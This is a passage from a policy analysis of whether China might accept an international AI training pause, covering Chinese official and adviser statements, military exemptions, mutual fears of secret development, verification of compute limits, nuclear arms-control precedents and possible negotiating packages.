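Xinhua, the state news agency, covered the forum's opening speeches the same day but left out the debate about slowing down. If the government had wanted to present Gao's remarks as its answer to Amodei, Xinhua could easily have carried them.

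### Did Chinese diplomats propose a pause?

The Economist reported in May 2026, in *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma*, that Chinese diplomats had "floated the idea" of pausing AI development. It gave the claim only part of a sentence, with no name, date or place. None of the government statements discussed here contains such a proposal. The report may be based on a speech to the UN Security Council in July 2023, in which China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said people must keep the ability to press a pause button at critical moments. Like Xie's reference to brakes, this is a call only for the ability to stop. The diplomats may have gone further in private, but The Economist's sentence alone is weak evidence that Beijing has ever offered to pause.

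The same article has better evidence about advisers. It says that at an event at the US Capitol in April, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng, who heads Beijing's AI safety institute, called for global efforts to regulate and even slow AI. *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), from Tsinghua University's I-AIIG, confirms that Xue took part in the event, which Senator Bernie Sanders chaired, and that the scholars there issued a joint warning about existential risk. So at least two senior advisers have supported slowing down, and two others opposed it in Hong Kong.

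MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects many more sympathetic statements. MIRI, an American research institute that wants an international halt, has an interest in showing that China might join one. Its examples include the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which China, the United States and other countries agreed that international cooperation was the best way to address many AI risks, but did not agree to a halt.

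### How much authority each statement carries

| Level | Main statements | What they imply for a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Xi's Initiative of 2023 and Shanghai speech of 2026 | Equal rights, cooperation and open source; both predate Amodei's proposal |
| Ministry | Guo on 14 and 15 September; Ambassador Xie | Objections to confrontation, support for safeguards and "brakes" |
| Party journal | *Qiushi*, November | A warning about human survival, with no call to slow down |
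| State media | Global Times, September | The proposals are a way to contain China |
| Adviser | Gao and Gong against; Xue and Yi Zeng more sympathetic | Open disagreement |

The Chinese sources with the least authority are the most hostile to a slowdown. One explanation is that senior officials keep their options open and let newspapers make the harsh criticisms for them. Global Times does not set policy, but its editors choose experts whose views suit the official line, and *People's Daily* republished one of the attacks on its website. The advisers' disagreement is more informative. It suggests that the leadership has not decided the question, since scholars in such positions would be unlikely to contradict one another publicly in front of foreigners if it had.

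China's top leaders have not rejected a pause, but this is limited evidence that they are open to one. Governments rarely answer a foreign company's proposal in detail, and Washington has not made Beijing an offer that Xi could refuse. Trump himself dismissed calls for controls on 14 September.

### A refusal in principle, or an opening position

On one reading, Beijing regards AI development as a right it will not trade away. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" for China and says the country is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms (The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026)). George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Forlini that China does not need American permission to speed up or slow down. Tong Zhao, who studies arms control at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Economist that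 Chinese strategists are generally wary of agreements with a country whose technology is ahead of theirs. The Economist adds that the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century have left officials suspicious of deals that might slow China's development or lock it into second place.

Gao's statement fits this reading best. Zhao's point gives it some support, because the United States would be the stronger party even in an equal deal. Su and The Economist describe wariness of unequal deals, which supports this reading only if Beijing believes that no American offer could be equal.

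On the other reading, Beijing would accept limits on AI in return for relief from sanctions. The best evidence comes from Geneva in 2024, where American officials and technical experts met a Chinese delegation of political officials. People familiar with the talks told The Economist that the Chinese side refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its controls on advanced chips. Officials who rejected limits on AI in principle would have had little reason to set a condition for discussing them. The 2023 Initiative's combination of safety and sanctions, Xiang's complaint and Xie's remarks about an iron curtain also fit this reading.

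But China's conditions seem to have changed since Geneva. CGTN's *China and US agree to launch intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Beijing agreed to an official dialogue on AI in May 2026. Washington still restricted the best chips at the time, so sanctions relief is evidently no longer a condition for talking, though it may remain one for accepting limits. Beijing has also held back large-scale imports of the H200 chips that Washington approved, so permission to buy more Nvidia chips might not matter much to it. Easing restrictions on chipmaking tools or blacklisted companies could matter more.

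A third possibility is that Chinese officials ask for sanctions relief because they expect Washington to refuse, so that they could decline a pause without appearing careless about safety. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, suspects something similar. He told The Economist that China's stated concerns are performative and meant "to make the Americans look bad". Such a tactic would be hard to distinguish from sincere bargaining as long as Washington offers nothing.

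The second reading explains the ministry's statements better, particularly Guo's second reply and Xie's interview. But sanctions relief might still not be enough, because it would not resolve Gao's objection or Beijing's fear that the Americans might secretly break an agreement.

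## Military exemptions and the fear of secret American development

A military exemption is a clause that leaves defence or intelligence AI work outside an agreement's limits. Governments often insist on one. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, does not apply to systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. If a pause had a similar clause, the United States could keep training stronger models for its armed forces while Chinese companies stayed within the limits. China could use the exemption too, but it has far fewer chips and would gain much less.

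### Why an exemption would favour the United States

Frontier models are general-purpose, so military models are hard to separate from civil ones. A model that helps a bank find and fix flaws in its software can also find flaws in a foreign power grid. A defence ministry that trained a stronger model under an exemption would therefore also have a stronger civil model. When the pause ended, the ministry could pass the model or the methods behind it to companies, which would strengthen the restart effect.

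On the earlier estimate, the United States would have about 38 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2027 and China about 5.3 million. If each country set aside 5 per cent for military training runs exempt from the pause, the American programme would have 1.9 million, more than a third of China's total, and the Chinese programme would have 265,000. A pause would also leave American labs with spare chips, which the government could rent.

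China would also lose its main way of keeping up, because a classified programme releases no models or papers to learn from. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that American labs do research 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones. If both countries' military programmes continued in secret at their present pace, a seven-month gap would grow to about 18 months in two years. At half that pace, it would grow to between 12 and 13 months. Released Chinese models might match released American ones in the meantime, so public rankings could show China catching up while its armed forces fell behind.

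None of this would break the agreement. China could discover the American programme on the first day and still have no grounds for complaint.

A narrower exemption would do much less damage. It could let armed forces use and adapt any existing model but hold them to the same training ceiling as everyone else. The United States would still run more copies, but neither side could legally develop a stronger model. China would then have to worry only about secret violations.

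### What American labs do for the government

Beijing would expect a secret American programme only if it believed that the labs have stronger models than the public has seen, that the government can direct or share their work, and that China would find out too late. The labs have said openly that they have unreleased models, and their work for the government is well documented.

In July 2025, the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security missions (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Each contract was worth up to $200 million. Thirteen months later, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's AI portal (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

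*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on contract records that The Intercept, an American news site, sued the government to obtain. It describes a close relationship between the military and the same four companies. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) adds that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". Such a tool would differ from the public version of ChatGPT, so Beijing has good reason to think that public products are a poor guide to what the Pentagon has.

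But these contracts are for adapting and using models, and they are not evidence that anyone is secretly training a stronger one for the military. Relations between the labs and the Pentagon can also break down. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the department was about to stop using Anthropic for classified work, while starting to deploy frontier models tuned for military use.

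The White House has tightened its links with the companies. On 29 September it reached a voluntary accord with them, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Days later, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, describes a task force that will consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure providers as well as AI companies. That is hardly a plan for a secret laboratory, but the name and the choice of an intelligence chief would look suspicious to Beijing, particularly since a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme for AGI in 2024.

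### The cryptography statement of 5 December

The best recent evidence for Beijing's suspicion is a joint statement by two American labs. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

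The companies did not claim to have told Washington first, but they mention no other government. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, whose chief technical officer confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. On 2 December, three days before the companies' statement, the NSA told operators of American national security systems to switch immediately to post-quantum encryption, which does not share the weaknesses.

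A suspicious reader in Beijing could conclude that American agencies knew for weeks or months about flaws in algorithms that Chinese networks also use, and could have exploited them. There is no public evidence that they did. If Washington had wanted to keep the flaws to exploit, it would have done better to say nothing, because a public warning prompts everyone, including China, to replace the weak algorithms. The companies also said that the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public.

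By contrast, Anthropic had published two earlier discoveries in July. Both were attacks that its Mythos Preview model had helped find, one on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and the other on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), neither affected any system in use. Keeping the more dangerous findings secret is sensible, but it means Beijing will hear least about the American discoveries that matter most to its security.

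The White House promoted the joint statement together with one from Clayton, who called cooperation between the companies and the government essential to national security. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe the statements as a coordinated attempt to calm the public after a week of confusing warnings. The researchers made these discoveries by testing models they had already trained, which a training halt would allow. American agencies could therefore continue to benefit from such work even if everyone obeyed the halt, though the episode does not show that the labs would break a pause.

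### Chinese reactions

Early coverage in China was restrained. 凤凰网's *OpenAI与Anthropic联合声明* (2026) reported the statement without accusing anyone and noted that neither company had said whether the weaknesses could be exploited in practice. CGTN's *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption* (2026) led with the American companies' appeal to adopt stronger encryption.

China also has some related ability. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) reports that researchers at Finnish and Chinese universities credited Chinese models with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to protect data against future computers. This doesn't show that Chinese models could find the mathematical weaknesses the American labs found, but it makes a complete American monopoly less likely.

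Chinese officials were already worried about American models before December. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) describes private fear in China of a closed model that the country cannot use or examine. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, named both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in his September essay. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that he did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. Chen was concerned about capability, which an exemption for training would let the United States increase.

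Writing by Chinese military scholars supports this view. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare in 2024 and found that China's defence experts saw serious technical obstacles to their country's use of military AI. According to McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, leading strategists in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) have called arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and they think that concessions in arms control talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China under President Biden, doesn't name the strategists, and he uses their views to argue for tighter export controls. But strategists with the attitude he describes would see a military exemption as a typical trick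 by the stronger side.

### Washington has the same fear

American officials suspect that China would cheat on a pause, and their suspicion stems from military-civil fusion, a Chinese policy of sharing technology, staff and facilities between companies, universities and the armed forces. The policy could allow the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to benefit from any civilian model. A 2017 law also requires Chinese organisations to assist intelligence work. In 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the PLA had adapted Meta's open-weight Llama model for military use.

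China has its own, compulsory version of the arrangement that the December statement revealed. Since September 2021, companies that sell network products in China have had to report security flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. Western security researchers suspect that Chinese intelligence uses this early notice to attack foreign systems. Each government can therefore accuse the other of getting a head start on flaws that affect everyone.

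Accusations like these have become common. In July, Beijing described Anthropic's coding tool as a security back door, while committees of the US House of Representatives investigated American companies that used Chinese models (Constantin, *China and the US now warn against each other's AI*, 2026). Britain's cybersecurity agency predicted this autumn that China was "highly likely" to use AI frequently for hacking by 2028. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called the prediction speculation without evidence and asked for new rules under the United Nations (Global Times, *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims*, 2026).

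The two fears are similar but not equally strong on every point.

| Condition for a secret programme | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Enough chips for a large one | Yes, with plenty left over | Yes, but only by taking them from other uses |
| Power to make companies take part | Limited, as the break with Anthropic suggests | Strong |
| Ability to keep it secret | Weaker, because of lawsuits, the press and outspoken employees | Stronger |

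The Intercept got its contract records by suing the Pentagon, and no journalist could do the same to the PLA. More than a thousand employees of American labs have signed a public petition about the dangers of their own work, so a large illegal American programme would probably leak. Staff on an exempt programme, however, would have no violation to report. Beijing therefore has most reason to fear secret American development if the agreement permits military training. Washington's fear of secret Chinese development is most reasonable under an agreement that bans such training but has no inspections.

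### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention shows how badly a ban without inspections can fail. It opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, with the Soviet Union as one of its three depositaries. It bans biological agents except in types and quantities that have a protective or other peaceful purpose. That exception resembles a military exemption, because research on defending against a disease can look much like research on spreading it.

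The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, ran much of the programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. The outside world learned the details only after two senior scientists left, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

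Alibek later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed President Nixon's 1969 announcement that the United States was giving up its biological weapons. As far as anyone has shown, they were wrong, but their suspicion made it easier to justify a programme that broke the treaty. A Chinese government that wrongly suspected secret American training might justify secret training of its own in the same way, which would confirm Washington's fears.

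The case fits Washington's suspicion of Beijing better than Beijing's suspicion of Washington, because the more closed country cheated and the more open one had already stopped. Cheating on a training halt today would also be harder than the case suggests, because a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of scarce chips and a great deal of electricity, whereas a biological laboratory looks like many other laboratories.

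### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

China and the United States have agreed on one limit to military AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) of Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, consider this the most significant result of official AI talks that had otherwise achieved little. They suggest building on it with a formal dialogue about other military uses of AI.

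McGuire expects little from that. He calls the nuclear case "likely a class of one", because he sees no other military capability in which both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI. The statement was also unusually easy to agree to, because neither leader had to cancel a programme, accept an inspector or train a weaker model, and neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. A rule against using AI to choose targets or break into networks would require both armed forces to give up something they value.

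If McGuire is right, both governments would probably demand a military exemption before signing a pause. But his argument is about using AI in weapons and operations, and a training ceiling would still let both armies use the models they have. That narrower exemption is more realistic than a ban on military AI, but it would require far more of both governments than the 2024 statement did, because they would have to forgo stronger models and let someone check that they had.

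### What monitoring could show

Large training runs need equipment that outsiders can at least partly observe. McGuire thinks any agreement with China on AI safety would be impossible to verify, which is too pessimistic about these runs.

| Source of information | What it could show | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Where large data centers are, and roughly how much power and cooling they have | Who uses the chips, and for what |
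| Electricity use | Roughly how much computing is going on | Whether it is training or inference |
| Records of chip production and sales | How many chips each country has | What the chips are doing |
| Visits by inspectors | The number and type of chips, and how they are connected | What a particular program does |
| Training records | Whether a model was likely to exceed the ceiling | Whether the records are complete |

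A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips needs about 140 megawatts with its cooling, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. China and the United States could each find a site that size in the other country by satellite, but the images would not show whether it was training a new military model or running existing models for customers. Inspectors would need access to the site or its records to tell the difference, and a military exemption would probably keep them out of the sites that worried China most.

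Size will also become a less reliable sign as training becomes more efficient. If the power needed falls fourfold each year, as assumed earlier, the same run would need only about 35 megawatts a year later. Monitoring would therefore have to become more intrusive during a long pause, or the governments would have to accept less certainty.

### Why the weaker side may see inspection as espionage

Inspectors who can count chips can also report on a country's strength. In China, they would learn how well Huawei's clusters work, which factories supply them and where the most important sites are. They might also find restricted Nvidia chips, which would give Washington evidence for new sanctions. If they found fewer chips than American officials had feared, Washington might decide that it could win a race safely and needed an agreement less.

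The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman see this as a general reason arms control is rare. Monitoring has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but what it reveals may also help the other side attack or gain an advantage. A weaker state has more to fear, since it may depend on its rival's uncertainty about how weak it is. In 1955, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev dismissed an American proposal for each side to fly over the other's military sites, calling it spying. American satellites photographed the Soviet Union a few years later and found far fewer long-range missiles than many in Washington had expected.

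China can also point to a case in which inspectors spied. American officials acknowledged in 1999 that American intelligence officers had worked undercover in the United Nations teams that searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s.

Stronger countries object to inspections as well. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft system of inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because visits might expose its biodefence work and its companies' trade secrets. American AI labs' secrets are more valuable than those of Chinese labs, and a Chinese inspector who learned how American labs train their models could save Chinese labs months of work. Reciprocal inspections might therefore help China catch up, which gives Washington its own reason to limit them. But limited inspections would do little to reassure Beijing about American military work.

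## The terms on which China might accept a limit

China's record in nuclear arms control suggests that it might accept a limit on AI once a limit would no longer keep it in second place. China rejected a treaty that would have hampered the development of its first bomb, and it signed a test ban only after finishing the tests it wanted. It still refuses to negotiate over the size of its arsenal while the American arsenal is much larger.

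### What China accepted and refused in nuclear arms control

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to test nuclear weapons only underground. China, which had not yet tested one, called the treaty a fraud meant to preserve the three countries' monopoly, and exploded its first bomb in October 1964. It also stayed out of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, objecting that it was discriminatory, even though the treaty recognised China as one of five legitimate nuclear powers. Self-interest therefore doesn't explain all of China's record.

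The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in September 1992. Over the following years, while diplomats in Geneva negotiated a complete ban, China carried out seven more tests. Western analysts generally think it was developing smaller warheads for a new generation of missiles. After the last test, on 29 July 1996, China declared a moratorium, and that September it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on the day it opened for signature.

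When China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, it had carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000. The ban made this difference permanent, but China signed because its own warheads were now good enough. It has not ratified the treaty, and neither has the United States, whose Senate voted it down in 1999.

When negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, China bargained over inspections, which it feared would be a cover for spying. Under the treaty, at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council must approve any inspection on a country's territory. China did accept regular foreign inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it ratified in 1997 and which bans the weapons for every member.

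Getting China to accept limits on warhead numbers has been much harder. In 2020 the first Trump administration wanted China to join its nuclear talks with Russia. Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, replied that China would gladly take part if the United States first cut its arsenal to China's level, which he did not expect. The American stockpile was then more than ten times as large as China's. By 2025, after a rapid Chinese build-up, it was about six times as large, so Beijing had lost little by refusing.

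China's position has barely changed. Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but made no arms-control commitments (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). China has long resisted formal talks on the grounds that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

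Outside the military field, China has accepted limits that came with financial help and extra time. It stayed out of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, until the members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund for poorer countries. China joined the following year, and as a developing country it had ten more years than rich countries to comply.

On this evidence, Beijing would want to get close to the American level before a ceiling on AI took effect. It would ask the side with more chips to give up more, and it would try to restrict what inspectors could see. Offers of technology or money might make up for some of its losses.

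### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

A few hundred warheads that can survive an attack may be enough to deter a much larger nuclear power, so China could stop nuclear testing without matching the American arsenal. Nobody knows of a similar point at which more AI capability stops being useful. China would therefore have less reason to feel safe after catching up once, particularly if American companies kept far more chips.

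Fu Cong's demand would also be harder to meet for AI chips than for warheads. On the earlier estimate, the United States will have about seven times as many AI chips as China at the start of 2027, so it would have to switch off roughly six out of every seven to come down to China's level. No American government is likely to agree to that, because these chips, unlike warheads in storage, serve paying customers.

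In other ways, a limit on AI would be easier for China to accept than the test ban was. The United States gave up little by signing the ban in 1996 because it had already stopped testing. A training halt would stop American companies in the middle of rapid progress, so China would gain something by signing that it could not get by waiting. If the terms let China keep training, it could also reach the level of released American models within about a year and a half. And unlike a nuclear test in Nevada, an accident with an American model could threaten China.

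### What a ban on superintelligence would ask of China

The most detailed proposal for a halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its first article forbids members from developing or deploying superintelligence and requires them to help, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop anyone else from doing so.

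The researchers concede that the United States would be giving up its lead. That is true of the race to superintelligence, but China's models would still trail American ones during the ban. The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, and DeepSeek's V3 model, from December 2024, already needed about three times that. Companies in both countries could keep using their existing models, but a Chinese lab could not legally train a new one to match the best American model. The gap of about seven months would therefore last as long as the ban, unless the two governments also agreed to retire the strongest existing models.

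This is close to the freeze that Chinese commentators object to. A ceiling at the American level would suit Beijing much better, but MIRI thinks it would be more dangerous because it would let more developers reach that level.

Under MIRI's proposal, only members could own or operate AI chips and chip factories that might lead to superintelligence without supervision. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. The American rule on remote access applies only from roughly 760 H200s, so MIRI's inspectors would visit far smaller sites, probably including most of the 500 or so AI computing centers that Chinese local governments have promoted.

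Inspection on that scale would be very hard for Beijing to accept, but it would also give Chinese negotiators a good argument against US export controls. Washington restricts chip sales because it cannot control what Chinese buyers do with the chips. If inspectors monitored every sizeable cluster in China, much of the security case for the controls would disappear.

A country that withdrew from the treaty would lose a member's right to own the chips, and the remaining members would have to help stop it or stand aside. The draft is deliberately stricter than the NPT on withdrawal, on the grounds that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once. The rule would also bind the United States, but China would be easier to isolate because it has fewer allies among the countries that make chips and chipmaking tools.

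An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrows from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The NPT divides countries into those that may have the weapons and those that may not, while the chemical convention has the same rules for everybody. A treaty that let American companies keep models that Chinese companies could not build would look to Beijing like an NPT in which China was one of the countries denied the weapons.

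### What a verified slowdown would ask

*AI 2040: Plan A* describes a slowdown that the United States and China could both verify. A slowdown would restrict China less at the start than a ban would, because Chinese labs could keep training models.

The limit could be a common ceiling that rose at a set rate. Suppose it began at the American level and rose half as fast as American capability does now. Chinese labs below the ceiling could keep their present pace while American labs slowed to half of theirs. With the rates of research and learning assumed earlier, the gap would shrink from seven months to about three by the end of the first year and about one by the end of the second. The ceiling would not begin to restrict China until then.

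A rising ceiling would also reduce the restart effect, because American companies could never go faster than the next step allowed. How a limit ends therefore matters as much to China as the terms on which it joins, and Beijing would have good reason to ask for a gradual end, with long notice before either side could leave.

The drawback is that inspectors would have to measure progress continually. They can check a fixed limit on training compute by counting chips and hours, but deciding whether a new model is six months or nine months better than the last one requires judgement. Each government would suspect the other of judging in its own favour.

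### Four packages compared

The table compares four possible arrangements two years after they start in January 2027. It assumes that American companies keep buying chips as forecast. In each of the three halts, Chinese labs may train models up to the level of the best released American model. Pacing means half speed, which is much slower than anything American companies have offered.

| Package | Gap between released models | US-to-China chip ratio | What China has to do |
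|---|---|---|---|
| Halt, export controls kept | None | 22 to 1 | Stop at the ceiling and admit inspectors |
| Halt, export controls eased | None, and reached sooner | 20 to 1 with 600,000 more H200s | The same, and rely more on American chips |
| Halt, chip stocks frozen on both sides | None | 7 to 1 | The same, and stop adding chips |
| American pacing alone | About 1 month | 22 to 1 | Nothing |

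If Washington kept its controls, a halt would let China nearly match the United States in models but leave it much further behind in its ability to run them. Chinese labs would also catch up more slowly than in the past, because the November rule has cut off much of their rented capacity. Such a deal is worth signing only if Beijing takes the risk of catastrophe seriously or expects to fall well behind without a deal.

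As a concession, easing the controls would matter only if China imported an enormous number of chips. The 600,000 or so H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong in November would lower the ratio only from 22:1 to 20:1. To keep it at 7:1, China would have to import about 14 million H200s in two years, more than 20 times the number waiting in Hong Kong. Easing the controls on chipmaking tools would help for longer and would suit Beijing's wish for self-reliance, but it would do little during a two-year halt because factories take years to install and master new machines.

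A freeze on chip stocks would improve China's relative position over two years more than any likely concession on exports. But it would conflict with Beijing's industrial policy, because Huawei, SMIC and CXMT are expanding as fast as they can and a freeze would limit them to replacing existing chips.

Negotiators could instead set the same cap for both countries. If each could have 38 million H100-equivalents, the American stock would stop growing immediately and China's could grow sevenfold. This would meet the Chinese demand for equal rules. But if China relied only on its own factories, it would not reach the cap until 2031 on the fast path described earlier, or 2033 on the slow one.

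Fixed shares are another possibility, but their history is discouraging. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. American codebreakers had read Japan's telegrams and knew it would settle for that. Japanese nationalists resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. A ratio of one to seven would be far more humiliating for China, so its share would probably have to rise over time.

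American pacing alone is the only package that requires nothing of China. Chinese models would still be about a month behind after two years, but no ceiling would stop them from overtaking American ones. Nuclear testing followed a similar course from 1992 to 1996, when the United States had stopped and China had not. China used that time to finish its test programme, and then it signed the test ban treaty. American pacing could similarly make a later agreement easier, by letting Chinese labs get close enough that a common ceiling no longer looked like a way to lock in an American lead. But Washington would have to trust Beijing to stop there, and China, unlike in the 1990s, would have had a chance to take the lead.

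### Whether to tighten chip controls while asking for cooperation

Amodei wants Washington to seek China's cooperation while maintaining its export controls, and McGuire, at the Council on Foreign Relations, wants it to hold talks while tightening the controls. One argument for combining the two is that a country that expects to fall further behind has more to gain from stopping the race, so controls that slow Chinese labs also make a halt more attractive to Beijing. Another is that the United States would still have its lead if talks failed or China cheated.

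Critics think an agreement is impossible while Washington restricts China's access to chips. Xiang Ligang, the analyst quoted in Global Times, called it contradictory to ask China for help while imposing such restrictions. The restrictions support the suspicion that safety is a pretext for containment. They also push China to build its own supply chain, which leaves Washington with less to offer as China progresses.

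The disagreement depends largely on whether the controls are negotiable. If Washington would relax them in return for verified limits, Beijing has a reason to sign an agreement and comply with it. If Washington intends to keep them whatever China does, they may still make Beijing more eager to stop the race, but Beijing would not get them lifted by complying. Amodei's plan would mostly keep the controls regardless of what China does.

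Washington has bargained with export controls before. In November 2025 it suspended the Affiliates Rule, and Beijing suspended new restrictions on rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need. Both suspensions were temporary, and American chip policy has changed direction several times in two years, so China would put little trust in a promise of future relief. It could rely on chips that had already arrived, but Washington could not take those back if China then broke the agreement. Each side would probably have to deliver in stages, with chips or tools arriving as inspectors confirmed each step.

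Linking an AI agreement to other issues can also work against safety. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan. If an AI agreement depended on chip sales, a dispute over chips could end the inspections too.

China may also want chips less than American negotiators assume. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying on 20 November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese orders had been few. He attributed the low orders to China's effort to develop its own chips, though he thinks it is probably many years behind. Chipmaking tools would be a stronger inducement because they would help that effort, which also makes Washington less likely to offer them.

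### The US-China AI dialogue since September 2026

The two governments have begun to talk about AI safety but have not publicly discussed a halt or pacing. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first session in New York on 20 September. China's commerce ministry described it as part of the regular trade consultations, so the same officials discuss AI risks, tariffs and sanctions, which links these issues to some extent.

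The Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 reported that Bessent said he wanted the two sides to reach a shared understanding of the main risks, including agents that escape control and attacks by non-state groups. He blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face attack and added that the labs were free to slow down at any time, which leaves the pace of development to the companies rather than to diplomacy.

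Presidents Trump and Xi approved the arrangement during Xi's visit to Washington later that week. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House promised another meeting by November and a communication channel for serious incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gave much the same account but used the ordinary term. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry said two days later that it was willing to continue the exchanges but still wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance.

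The incident channel could be useful even without a limit on training. If a Chinese company detected a swarm of American agents attacking its servers, Beijing could use the channel to find out quickly whether the attack was an accident or an act of the US government. But neither government has explained which incidents would count. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

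A week earlier, Bessent had said he expected the presidents' November meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue, and the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods would be a modest step towards a limit, because governments cannot enforce a capability ceiling without agreeing on how to measure capability.

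The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but there is no public sign that a separate round of the dialogue took place. Trump said afterwards that both sides wanted at least minimum guardrails but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent announced an agreement that humans must be involved in any major military action that uses AI. That would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons.

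The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention this agreement. In it, Xi calls for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control. His words are compatible with Bessent's announcement but commit China to much less. Neither Xinhua nor Bessent reported any progress on testing methods or the incident channel.

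Washington had tightened its chip controls three days before the summit. Earlier in the month, He Lifeng had expressed "serious concern" about recent American trade restrictions in a call with Bessent, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026). The summit still went ahead, so new controls do not stop Beijing from talking or endorsing general principles. That does not mean it would accept inspectors or a ceiling under the same conditions, since those would require it to give something up.

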